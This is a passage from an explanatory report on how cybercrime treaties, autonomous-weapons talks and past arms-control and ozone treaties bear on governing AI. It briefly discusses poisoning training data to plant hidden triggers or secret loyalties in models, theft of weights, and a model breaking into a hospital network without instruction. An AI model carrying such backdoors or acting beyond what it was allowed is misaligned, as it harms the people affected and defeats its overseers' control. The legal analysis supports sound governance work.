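The convention does not mention AI. It requires each party to criminalize certain acts committed intentionally and "without right", meaning without permission or another lawful justification. These acts include *illegal access*, which is entering all or part of a computer system, and *data interference*, which is damaging, deleting, deteriorating, altering or suppressing computer data. The definition of computer data includes programs and any information in a form that a computer can process, so it covers model weights and training data.

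The UN Convention against Cybercrime could gain more members than the Budapest Convention, whose wording it closely follows in its offences of illegal access and interference with electronic data. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and more than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including China and Russia but not the United States. It will enter into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and few signatories had ratified it by early 2026. The UN Convention against Corruption, which deals with bribery, needed only 30 ratifications and still took two years from signature to entry into force.

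Some forms of tampering with AI fit these offences easily, while others fall outside both.

| What the person does | Illegal access? | Data interference? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks into a developer's network and alters the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Hacks in and copies the weights | Yes | No |
| Works for the developer and secretly retrains the model | Probably not | Yes |
| Works for the developer and copies weights he may lawfully open | Probably not | No |
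| Hacks a public code collection and replaces files with poisoned ones | Yes | Yes |
| Posts poisoned files under his own account | No | Doubtful |

### Poisoned training data

The last case in the table is the hardest, as it is under American law, because the poisoner does not enter any system without permission or alter any existing file. The developer's own training run changes the weights.

A prosecutor could still argue that the poisoner altered the weights indirectly, using the developer's training process as his tool. The explanatory report to the Budapest Convention treats planting a virus as an alteration of data, and a virus, like poisoned data, can reach its victim because the victim downloads it.

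The comparison is weak, though, because a virus contains instructions that change the victim's files once it runs, while a poisoned text is only text and does nothing unless a developer chooses to train on it. The prosecutor would also have to show that the poisoner acted without right and intended to change a model. A company that tells people its chatbot may learn from public websites has arguably accepted that strangers will influence the chatbot. A court might distinguish a novelist who hopes that models will imitate her style from an attacker who plants a hidden trigger, but the treaties contain no test for doing so.

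In Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical case, the intelligence officers' use of stolen logins is plainly illegal access. That is a much safer charge for prosecutors than the poisoning, even though the poisoning causes most of the damage.

The treaties have the same gap as American computer fraud law when a company's chief executive orders a secret loyalty built into its AI, because the company has arguably permitted the change.

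### Stolen weights

The offence of data interference covers changes to data, but theft of weights usually leaves the original unchanged. A hacker still commits illegal access by breaking in, and may also commit *illegal interception* if he captures the weights during a private transfer. An employee who copies a file he is allowed to open commits none of these offences, so prosecutors would need national trade secret laws, such as those American prosecutors used against Linwei Ding.

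The UN convention also has an offence of theft or fraud by computer, but it requires a "loss of property" to the victim. A developer whose weights someone has copied still has them, so its lawyers would have to argue that losing the secrecy of the weights, which may have been worth billions, counts as a loss of property. The outcome would probably depend on how each country wrote the offence into its own law.

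If the gang in the hospital case had hacked the developer instead of bribing an engineer, the Budapest Convention would cover both the theft and the attack on the hospitals' billing systems. Using AI would make no difference to the charges. The treaty also prohibits making or selling a program "designed or adapted primarily" for committing such offences. A model the gang had trained specifically to break into networks could meet this test, but a general-purpose model with its refusals removed might not, since most of what it can do is lawful.

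The treaty's rules on cooperation may help more than its list of crimes. Parties must keep a contact point open at all hours, and police in one country can ask another to preserve data quickly, before a suspect deletes it, and to keep it for at least 60 days. Each party must also give its own investigators the power to remove data from a computer they have searched. If the gang kept the weights on a server in Japan, Japanese police could find and delete that copy. They could do nothing about copies they did not know of, or about a server in a country outside the treaty.

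The Budapest Convention requires states to punish crimes under their own laws, but it does not forbid a state's intelligence service to break into foreign computers. A party may refuse to assist an investigation that it thinks would harm its security. A government is unlikely to hand over officers whom it ordered to steal a rival's model weights.

The intent requirement also excludes most cases in which people lose control of an AI. If a model breaks into a hospital's network without being instructed to, no person has intentionally entered the system. The developer may have been careless, but neither treaty makes such carelessness a crime.

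### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Two newer UN bodies deal with AI directly, though neither can bind anyone. The General Assembly created them by a resolution in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives, and assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners.

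The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The resolution provided for two documents that year, a summary report from the panel and a summary of the Dialogue's discussions by its co-chairs. The first Dialogue was due to take place in Geneva in July. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments which law to pass. Neither the panel's report nor the co-chairs' summary creates duties for states.

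Such bodies can still help governments prepare a treaty. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted the climate convention two years later. The AI panel could give negotiators a shared account of the risks, although, judging by its vote, the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, may not accept it. The resolution also confines both bodies to non-military AI. Governments discuss military uses elsewhere, including in talks on autonomous weapons that have gone on for more than a decade.

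## Why is there still no treaty on autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. One example is a drone that recognises a tank by its shape and strikes it without anyone's approval. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons for more than twelve years and agreed on a definition and an outline of rules. They have no treaty because they hold the talks in a forum where a single state can block a decision, and the United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules.

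### From an expert meeting to an outline

The forum for talks on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 parties. Its bans and limits are in separate protocols, each on one kind of weapon, and a state is bound only by the protocols it accepts. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. Negotiators agreed on it before armies widely used such lasers, so campaigners cite it as proof that states can ban a weapon early.

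In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called for a pause in the development of autonomous weapons, and a coalition of campaign groups began to press for a ban. That November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold an informal expert meeting in Geneva in May 2014. A formal Group of Governmental Experts first met in 2017 and agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 the parties asked the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty.

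The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft and revised it over three years of meetings. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of his draft, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

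### What the draft would ban and what it would regulate

Many of the states that want a treaty favour banning some autonomous weapons outright and regulating the rest. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, takes this approach. It would ban the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and of any whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. States could not make, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. They could use other autonomous weapons, but should keep them under human control, review their legality, test them in realistic conditions and train their operators.

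These bans mostly repeat the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes that law, considered a later version of the draft strong enough for negotiations to begin. But it asked for two additions in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

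The ICRC wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its proposed wording covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, which closely follows the landmine treaty's definition of a mine. It found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering.

The ICRC also wanted to limit autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time a drone finds it. Earlier drafts included this limit, but negotiators removed it.

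The September report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by its operator. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said for the record that the designer's purpose does not matter. The definition covers a missile that searches for any vehicle of a certain type, but appears to exclude one that a crew fires at a particular formation they have identified themselves.

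The scope of the definition is still open to dispute. The final text covers components "operating together" with a weapon, whereas earlier drafts said "functionally integrated". In EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that the new wording could cover a distant sensor merely because it can pass data to a weapon. States might then have to review the sensor's legality as though it were part of the weapon.

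### What counts as human control

The December draft does not require a person to approve each attack. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that In den Bosch had asked delegations whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. The draft in effect accepted that they could. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, it proposed that commanders limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and that they be able to deactivate the weapon in time or rely on it to disable itself.

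Suppose a commander sends twenty drones to attack armoured vehicles within a square five kilometres wide, for thirty minutes. Nobody sees the targets before the drones strike. Under the December draft, the commander could still be in control if she knew the drones and the area well enough to anticipate the results. If refugees on tractors entered the square after the launch, much would depend on whether she could call the drones back.

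That draft also asked states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, including by learning while operating. This was the draft's most direct protection against loss of control. After the group adopted its report in September, the French delegate said limits on such changes were among the elements still missing, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

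Negotiators also changed the central phrase to "control and human judgement". According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked instead for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. Without a ban, a government could deploy a weapon with very little human control and argue that the context required no more. The group also objected that the December draft no longer required a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The July 2026 version restored similar requirements. They are hard for AI to meet because the engineers who trained a model may be unable to explain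 why it mistook a tractor for a tank.

### Is the existing law of war enough?

Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, because the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI. On this view, a commander who fires a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians breaks the law whether or not the weapon uses AI. Russia also argued that autonomous weapons have large advantages and could reduce harm. A machine does not panic and might hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot, so a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths. The United States favoured voluntary norms and wanted states to work out in more detail how existing rules apply. India warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding its peaceful uses.

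Supporters of a treaty reply that the law of war places duties on people and states, not on machines. Suppose an autonomous drone misidentifies a school bus as a troop carrier and destroys it. Its commander had seen it perform well in tests, and its engineers never intended it to attack buses. A prosecutor would generally have to prove intent, or something close to it, to convict any of them of a war crime. In den Bosch told Reuters in March 2026 that some states want new rules to close such gaps in accountability, as ThePrint reported.

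Defenders of the existing law can fairly answer that an ordinary missile strike can also kill civilians by mistake without anyone committing a crime, and that the state remains responsible for an unlawful attack. But such cases could become much more common if armies leave many more decisions to machines. Austria also raised the problem that governments may each interpret the general rules in their own way. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons, but the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not ratified it.

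Both sides accept that indiscriminate autonomous weapons are already illegal, so a treaty that only repeated this would change little. New law would matter most for weapons that a government could plausibly call lawful, especially those that target people. Under the general rules, each army decides for itself whether its machine can recognise a soldier who is trying to surrender. The best argument for a new treaty is that a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would take that decision away from armies.

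### Autonomy is hard to see

Compliance with a treaty on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify, because the only difference between a drone that waits for a person's approval before it fires and one that doesn't may be a software setting. An inspector could examine every drone in a warehouse without learning which kind they were, and the army could change the setting soon after the inspector left. Nuclear and chemical inspectors can at least look for materials that leave physical traces.

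Access to the software would help only until the army loaded a new version, and governments are unlikely to grant it anyway. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data. States would also be strongly tempted to cheat, because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that can choose its own targets keeps working when the link fails.

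Sceptics conclude that a ban would restrain only honest states. One reply is that the laws of war have never depended mainly on inspection. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, yet armies have largely kept to it. Investigators can also examine an attack afterwards, as they do when soldiers are accused of shooting prisoners.

For autonomous weapons, such an investigation would need reliable records. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep data from each attack and deposit a short code, calculated from the data, with an international body. If someone later questioned the attack, the army would hand over the data, and the body could recalculate the code to check that nobody had altered the data. The method cannot show that the data were accurate to begin with, and an army could secretly use drones that keep no records. The method would be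 more useful for settling disputes between states that mostly intend to comply than for catching a state determined to cheat.

### How one state can block a mandate

The CCW's parties were due to decide on the next step at their Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of negotiations in each of two years.

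On 29 October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, where all member states can vote on disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW to begin negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The vote overstates support for a treaty because the resolution referred only to "an instrument", which could be non-binding. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a better measure, though its count includes states that were only open to negotiating one.

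The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. Jurist reported that they will decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after it is drafted. This is some progress, because the previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument, but the main dispute remains unresolved.

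The CCW works by consensus, so the majority could not outvote the opponents. The chair proposes a decision, and any one of the 128 parties can block it by objecting. The threat of an objection also affects the text long before the final meeting. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the September report at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Other states had to accept this or lose the whole report. They would face the same problem when adopting a protocol.

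The United States has reasons to object to a protocol even though it could in theory let other countries write one and stay out. A protocol could turn public opinion against autonomous weapons, influence customary law and make allies reluctant to join operations that use them.

A serious argument for the consensus rule is that the countries that build autonomous weapons, whose membership matters most, take part partly because nobody can outvote them. The United States praised the September definition, which it had helped to adopt. South Korea wanted all major states in the process for similar reasons. But the rule slows negotiations, and the CCW has not produced a new protocol since 2003.

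Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. A single country could not then block the conference, but it could probably still block the protocol, because the conference must adopt a protocol in the same way as the original convention, which governments adopted by consensus.

### Leaving the forum

States have twice gone outside the CCW to ban a weapon. In 1996 its parties tightened the limits on landmines but did not ban them, so Canada invited willing governments to write a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. They negotiated it in Oslo in 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and refused exceptions that the United States wanted. Norway began a similar process in 2007 for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and often leave some unexploded where civilians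 may find them. Governments adopted a treaty banning cluster munitions fifteen months after their first meeting.

| | Landmine treaty | Cluster munition treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | Ottawa, December 1997 | Oslo, December 2008 |
| In force since | 1999 | 2010 |
| Parties | About 160 | About 110 |
| Major powers that never joined | United States, Russia, China, India | United States, Russia, China, India |
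| Withdrawals | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania (December 2025), Finland (January 2026), Poland (February 2026) | Lithuania (March 2025) |

The landmine treaty has had a considerable effect. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and open trade in anti-personnel mines has almost stopped. Even the United States, which never joined, used almost none for decades after 1991. But Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, and the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending it anti-personnel mines in 2024.

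All five countries that left the landmine treaty border Russia, and they said they needed to be free to use mines to defend themselves. Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a country at war when its withdrawal notice expires remains bound until the war ends. In 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, and other parties objected that the treaty does not allow suspension.

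States can also avoid the consensus rule by taking a treaty to the General Assembly, which decides by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. The Assembly adopted the treaty by a large majority a few days later.

Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for a process outside the CCW, according to The News International. Such a process might attract fewer than the 98 states in the campaigners' count. South Africa, for example, wants negotiations but warned against moving them out of the CCW, because splitting the talks could deepen divisions between states.

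A treaty without the major powers would also probably restrain them less than the landmine treaty did. Many armies had come to think they could do without anti-personnel mines, whereas the military value of autonomous weapons is growing. Campaigners against mines could also show the public photographs of mines in fields and of people the mines had maimed. But a government accused of letting a drone choose its own targets could answer that an operator had approved the strike, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it.

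## What do the nuclear, chemical, biological and ozone treaties show?

A ban on autonomous drones would be hard to verify, but governments have closely verified some earlier agreements. They have counted each other's missiles, weighed plutonium and destroyed tens of thousands of tonnes of poison gas in front of foreign inspectors. People who want a treaty on advanced AI often cite these agreements as proof that rivals can restrain a dangerous technology, but the agreements that worked mostly controlled physical goods that have to be made in factories. The Biological Weapons Convention, which covers living organisms, failed badly.

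### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government offered to give them up. Its plan began with a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson, whose advisers included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The committee proposed an international authority with a worldwide monopoly on most dangerous nuclear work, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts. The plan relied more on ownership than on inspection. If only the authority may run a uranium enrichment plant, any such plant run by a government is a violation, and nobody has to guess what the government intends to do with it.

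The report did not mention punishment, to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, disagreed. He told the United Nations on 14 June that violators must face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to ban the bomb first and discuss checks afterwards. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

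Each side wanted the other to go first. The American plan would have opened Soviet mines and laboratories to outsiders while the United States still had its bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to give up their bombs in return for a promise that nobody could yet check, while they were rapidly withdrawing their troops from Europe. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on Baruch's proposal on 31 December 1946, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

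A compromise on the veto would probably not have saved the plan. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. They also found that after a great shock, governments can adopt ideas that would normally look naive. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States officially offered to give up its monopoly on the bomb.

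An AI treaty would face the same dispute over who goes first. China might refuse inspectors until the United States stopped its largest training runs, while the United States might refuse to stop until inspectors could enter Chinese data centres. A freeze would also preserve the lead of whichever country was ahead. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue that rivals will not consider such a plan fair, and that the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan for this reason.

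### Counting nuclear material

By 1964 five countries had tested atomic bombs, and governments turned to the narrower aim of stopping other countries from getting them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons but required them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members gave up the right to build any, and in return gained access to nuclear technology for peaceful uses such as power stations. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

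The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the promise through *nuclear safeguards*, which are accounting and inspections meant to show that no one has diverted nuclear material to weapons. (These differ from the safeguards that make an AI model refuse requests.) *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the procedure. A country declares its nuclear facilities and keeps accounts of the material in them. Inspectors then visit, typically every one, three or twelve months depending on the material, and compare the accounts with what they find. They count containers, take samples, measure radiation and review film from cameras they have installed.

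Nuclear inspectors can't measure everything precisely, so they check many containers roughly and a few precisely. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium each, and its operator wants to steal 8 kilograms. If he empties four containers, a quick weighing of all 1,000 will expose him. If he instead takes 100 grams from each of 80 containers, a quick weighing might miss it. But if inspectors pick containers at random for precise measurement, each pick has a 92 per cent chance of missing those 80. The chance that 28 picks all miss is about 0.92²⁸, or 10 per cent, so 28 precise measurements give about a 90 per cent chance of catching him. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims for 90 to 95 per cent for the most sensitive material.

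The 8 kilograms in this example is the agency's *significant quantity* of plutonium, roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. A country may legally hold many times the significant quantity if its accounts are in order. The significant quantity determines how much inspection a facility gets, because inspectors must come often enough to notice the loss of that amount before a state could turn it into a weapon.

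*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) points out that the significant quantity also isn't the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, at its members' expense. The IAEA's main values have stayed the same since at least 1980. Compute thresholds for AI could also stay fixed, which would do more harm because they cover less as training methods improve. An AI treaty would therefore need a way to lower its threshold without a new round of ratification.

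The accounts of nuclear material have worked well at the sites they cover. According to Baker, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of it from a facility under full safeguards. States that wanted a bomb built secret facilities instead. Iraq came close to making one around 1990 while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency also missed secret work in Iran, Libya and Syria. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which inspectors can visit almost any location at short notice. Inspectors still depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

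Inspectors can't make a government comply, even when they can measure well whether it does. An exile group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002, and in 2015 Iran agreed to strict limits and close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Iran then went far beyond the limits. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran cut off much of the inspectors' access.

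Full safeguards apply only to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. For the five recognised nuclear powers, the International Atomic Energy Agency's conclusions for 2024 covered only "selected facilities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. This seriously weakens the comparison with AI, because a system copied from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would do the least inspection in the United States and China, the countries that most need it.

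### Counting missiles

The treaties on American and Soviet missiles are the better precedent for inspection between great powers. The first, in 1972, relied on satellites because the Soviet Union regarded inspectors as spies. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further, banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991.

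For thirteen years, American inspectors kept watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could check any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Most of this work needed little more than a tape measure and a scale.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended inspections to long-range missiles. Its successor, New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries exchanged data on every missile, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts removed its nose cone and covered the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without learning how they were built.

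Baker found only one allegation of a serious secret violation of these missile treaties with inspections. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and left the treaty in 2019. Inspections under that treaty had ended in 2001, so the discovery depended on American intelligence.

Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023 it suspended its part in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the limits, but neither could count the other's warheads any more.

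New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in decades. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. No firmer agreement followed. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the limits while the two sides worked on a new agreement. On 19 November he met the Russian and Chinese presidents in Shenzhen, where they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but no negotiations on new limits had begun by early December.

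Verifying an AI treaty would depend largely on whether inspectors could find anything as easy to count as a missile. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that they can't yet. Nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, but nobody can examine a model's weights and prove to a rival's experts what the model would do.

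Baker is more hopeful because he would have inspectors check the chips instead of the model. He argues that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking large training runs would be no worse than problems that nuclear negotiators solved. Engineers would first have to develop an affordable way to check what chips were doing without exposing a company's data, much as the covers hid the warheads' design. Governments would also have to start with limited inspections and expand them later.

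The history supports that second suggestion. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the two superpowers tried inspecting medium-range missiles before they risked it with long-range ones. But 42 years passed between Hiroshima and the INF Treaty. Supporters of an AI treaty usually want one within a few years, so they would have to take the same steps much faster.

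### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had to control substances that industry uses every day, so it sorts chemicals into three lists, or *schedules*, according to their danger and their ordinary uses.

| | Examples | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
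| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Plants must declare production, for most of these chemicals above one tonne a year |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a weapon in the First World War | Plants must declare production above 30 tonnes a year |

The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention only determine who must make declarations and accept routine inspections. The ban itself covers any toxic chemical that someone makes or holds for use as a weapon. Chlorine is not on the schedules because cities need it to treat their water, but using it as a weapon still breaks the convention. AI laws could likewise combine a broad ban on harmful purposes with closer checks on the most dangerous systems. Those systems would be hard to list, however. A laboratory can identify sarin from a sample, whereas a model's abilities are hard to measure and can change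 with fine-tuning.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects declared plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a *challenge inspection* of any site, which can begin within 12 hours of notice. Wasil and colleagues explain that the accused country cannot refuse, and that only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection. The country may still cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms inspectors enter. In the convention's first 25 years, no member ever demanded a challenge inspection, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would have been embarrassing and could have invited one in return. People who draft AI treaties like this power, but governments might not use it.

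The Chemical Weapons Convention's greatest success is the destruction of declared stockpiles. Inspectors watched eight countries destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, well after the original 2007 deadline. Inspectors could confirm the destruction because a nerve agent no longer exists once it is burned. Deleting an AI model's weights is harder to verify, because an inspector who watched a company do it couldn't tell whether someone had kept a copy.

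Even chemicals can be hidden, as Syria showed. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which ships carried abroad for destruction. But President Assad's government had not declared everything, and investigators found that its air force later used sarin and chlorine. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, while Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council. Inspectors gained much better access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The convention had helped remove most of a hostile government's stockpile during a civil war, but inspectors could not find the rest without that government's help.

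### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. It prohibits members from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors and, according to Wasil and colleagues, a permanent staff of three. Members send in yearly reports about their laboratories and disease outbreaks.

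The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for keeping the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it began a secret biological weapons programme at about the time the treaty was taking effect. From 1973 an organisation called Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people. It produced anthrax and smallpox in enormous quantities and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the full scale of the programme only after two senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

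Governments then tried to add inspections. Experts began studying possible methods in 1991, and diplomats later spent six years negotiating a protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said the inspections would miss a determined cheat, who could hide the work in a laboratory he did not have to declare. They also feared that inspectors would expose American drug companies' secrets.

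The same inspection system can miss cheats and still expose trade secrets. Vaccine plants and biological weapons plants use similar equipment, so a short visit may reveal a company's methods without establishing what the plant is for. Stricter inspections would catch more cheats but also expose more secrets. Missile factories posed this problem much less, because an inspector at the gate could recognise a missile without learning anything about civilian industry.

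Biological weapons are in some ways a closer parallel to AI than nuclear weapons are. Stolen anthrax can be grown and stolen model weights can be copied, but stolen plutonium doesn't multiply. Small teams can also do dangerous work with ordinary equipment. The parallel is incomplete because training a leading model takes a vast data centre, and no biological weapon needs anything so conspicuous. Once the weights exist, though, controlling them looks much more like controlling a germ than controlling plutonium. The Soviet case also suggests that an AI treaty should protect and reward insiders who report violations, since defectors exposed violations that had gone undetected under the convention.

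### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls industrial gases, and every member of the United Nations has joined it. Its main targets at first were chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The protocol at first required only a 50% cut in CFCs by about 2000. Governments later tightened this to a near-total ban, from 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

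Two measures made joining the Montreal Protocol attractive. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped selling to them in 1993. A country that stayed out could not take over the business that members had given up, because it could not sell to them, and it lost more trade with each new country that joined. Members also set up a fund in 1990, through which rich countries have paid more than $4 billion to help factories in poorer ones switch to other chemicals.

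An AI treaty could copy both measures using chips and computing services. Hatz describes one such proposal, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", whose members would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI and jointly restrict exports of essential equipment to non-members. This would work best while a few allied countries make nearly all the advanced chips. It would be much less effective against China, which has a large chip industry and a strong reason to expand it.

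Violations of the ozone treaty could also be detected without any country's permission. In 2018 researchers led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of the gas CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010, so somebody was making it illegally. Measurements in South Korea and Japan, combined with models of the wind, traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, where investigators had found foam factories using the gas. China's government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase.

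Nuclear tests also leave physical traces. According to Baker, a network of about 300 sensors, built to detect shock waves and particles in the air, picked up all six of North Korea's known tests. An AI training run doesn't spread any substance across borders. A large data centre uses a lot of power and gives off heat, which satellites may detect, but these signs show only that computers are running, not what they are doing. Detection was also slow for CFC-11, as the extra emissions went on for about five years before anyone reported them. The ozone layer could withstand that delay, but AI changes a great deal in five years.

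The comparison with CFCs is weaker still because AI involves far more money. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher (2025) contrasts a CFC market of about $10 billion with the chip designer Nvidia's market value at the time, $4 trillion. This exaggerates the gap by comparing sales with market value, but Nvidia's sales in the year to January 2025 were about $130 billion, still thirteen times as much. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs, and customers hardly noticed the change in their refrigerators, whereas a company told to stop building more capable AI models has no obvious substitute to sell.

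### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

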